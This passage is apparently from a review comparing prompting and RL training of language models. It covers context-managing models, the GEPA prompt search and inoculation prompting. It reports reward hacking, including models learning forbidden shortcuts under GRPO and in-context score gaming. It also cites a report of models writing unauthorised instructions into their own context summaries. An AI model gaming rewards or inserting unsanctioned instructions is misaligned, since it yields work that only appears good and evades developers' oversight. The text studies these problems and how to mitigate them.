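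Training on one task can also make a model worse at learning another. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on math with ordinary RL and then on the hard HoVer task, where its accuracy fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. A model first trained on math with the combined method learned HoVer almost as well as the original model did. The difference was smaller when the first subject was physics, with final scores of 19.9% after ordinary RL and 24.2% after combined training. At the same reward, the policy trained with the combined method also had up to 70% less KL divergence from the original model.

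### One skill, improved by instructions and by RL

In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) improved a single skill both by prompting and by training. Their models manage their own context by editing it as a file, so they can delete old search results or replace them with notes.

If a user already knows what the model should do, they can instruct it without having it make trial attempts first. For example, telling a model to shorten its context once the context passed a given length was enough to change when the model did so.

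To find better instructions automatically, the team used a loop similar to GEPA's. A stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, read Qwen3.6-27B's attempts at the tasks and rewrote its instructions. On a task that required storing many values outside the context and retrieving them later, Qwen's accuracy on new examples rose from 38.3% to 74.2%. Some of that gain may come from Claude's knowledge of how to do the task, which a reward would not have supplied.

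The team used RL to train the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on research questions. Its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult searches through documents, rose from 28.8% to 42.5%. The training used at least 17,920 attempts and 64 high-end GPUs. Before RL, the model scored six points lower when it managed its own context than when a fixed procedure summarised the context for it. After RL with each method, the two scored about the same, so RL had helped the small model overcome its difficulty with managing its own context.

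The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the larger gain from instructions doesn't show that instructions work better. A direct comparison would need one model, one set of tasks and no help from a stronger model.

### When a higher score is not an improvement

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the score's designers didn't want. RL training can make this a lasting habit. In-context reward hacking happens without any change to the model's weights, when the model keeps revising its output in response to feedback and the revisions raise the score at the expense of something else.

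Pyatkin and colleagues found a mild version of the problem when they trained models to follow instructions. The models learned to satisfy a constraint even when it spoiled the answer. Shao and colleagues tried to prevent a similar problem. A model rewarded simply for deleting text could earn the reward by deleting information it needed, so they gave the extra reward for efficiency only to successful attempts.

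In Song and colleagues' experiment with scientific abstracts, where the prompt included scores, the model could also have raised its score just by writing longer drafts. But models are often poor at improving from scores alone, which limits how far they can go wrong in this way. A program that tests many prompts and keeps the best can optimize a score much more strongly than the model does by itself.

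Agrawal and colleagues showed how powerful such a search can be when they used GEPA to find prompts that made the model do worse. The most harmful prompt still described the task correctly but added irrelevant facts. It lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model began to copy a placeholder from the instructions instead of writing its answer. This effect would have been hard to guess from the wording, and a search for high scores could find equally strange ways to satisfy a marking program.

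Choosing prompts by their score also exaggerates the improvement. In the storage task, the instructions that Shao and colleagues selected gained 61.5 points on the examples used to select them, but only 35.9 points on new ones. Luck and differences between the two sets of examples could both contribute to this gap.

Mistakes in the context can persist if the model copies them forward. Shao and colleagues cite an OpenAI report from September 2026 in which models summarising their own context in some cases wrote unauthorised instructions into the summary, which later affected their work. A developer can fix such a problem by editing the summary, whereas removing a trained behaviour from the weights requires more training or going back to an earlier copy of the model.

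### An instruction that changes what training teaches

Inoculation prompting is a training method in which developers ask the model for a behaviour they don't want. They leave the request out when they use the model, hoping the behaviour will disappear with it. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes a typical version for supervised training, in which a program picks one of three such requests at random and puts it before the user's first message in each example.

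*Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (October 2025) explains the effect by how much the model has to change. If the request already produces the behaviour, training puts little pressure on the model to show it more often in general. The model may instead learn to show it only when something in the context prompts it. The experiments support this explanation, because only requests that matched the behaviour worked.

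The second paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled *Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, gives a simple mathematical model. Its main idea can be written as

$$\Delta T = k\,(T_{\text{target}} - T_s)$$

Here $T_{\text{target}}$ is the level of a behaviour that training encourages, and $T_s$ is the level the model shows before training when given the request $s$. The difference between them is how far training has to move the model. The factor $k$ is the share of that change that carries over to prompts without the request, and $\Delta T$ is the resulting change in behaviour on those prompts.

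Suppose an unwanted behaviour appears in 90% of the training examples. Before training, the model shows it 5% of the time by default and 80% of the time when the prompt requests it. Training without the request would raise the default rate from 5% to 90%. Training with the request only has to raise the rate from 80% to 90%, so even if that whole increase carries over to prompts without the request ($k = 1$), the default rate rises only to 15%.

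The same formula applies to the skills developers want. A good request produces the unwanted behaviour but leaves the wanted skill at its starting level, so the model still has to learn the skill through training. If nothing carried over ($k = 0$), the model would lose the benefit of the training as well as the harm.

RL is more complicated because the request also changes which attempts the model makes. Suppose one of 16 attempts uses a forbidden shortcut and earns 1, while the others earn 0. GRPO gives the shortcut an advantage of 3.87 and makes it much more likely. If a request for the shortcut leads all 16 attempts to use it, they all earn 1, so every advantage is zero and the update doesn't reinforce the shortcut. But if only half of them use it, each of those gets an advantage of 1, so training still strengthens the shortcut. Whether the model then uses it without the request depends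 on how much of the training's effect carries over to prompts that don't ask for it.

The experiments in the paper on eliciting traits used only supervised training, but *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested the method with RL. The models became steadily better at following instructions, both with and without the inoculation prompt, so the useful skill carried over. When the researchers added a set of instructions to every test question, misaligned behaviour increased in all the models, most in those without any protection and barely at all in those trained with inoculation prompting. However, the rates varied greatly between training runs, so the average benefit is uncertain.

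These results are hard to explain if an instruction is just another way of giving a reward. A request for an unwanted behaviour implicitly rewards that behaviour. If this implicit reward simply added to the training reward, the trained model should show more of the behaviour. Inoculation prompting can instead make the model show less of it once the request is removed. The training reward still determines which outputs become more likely, but the instruction affects how much the weights must change to produce them and in which contexts the change appears.
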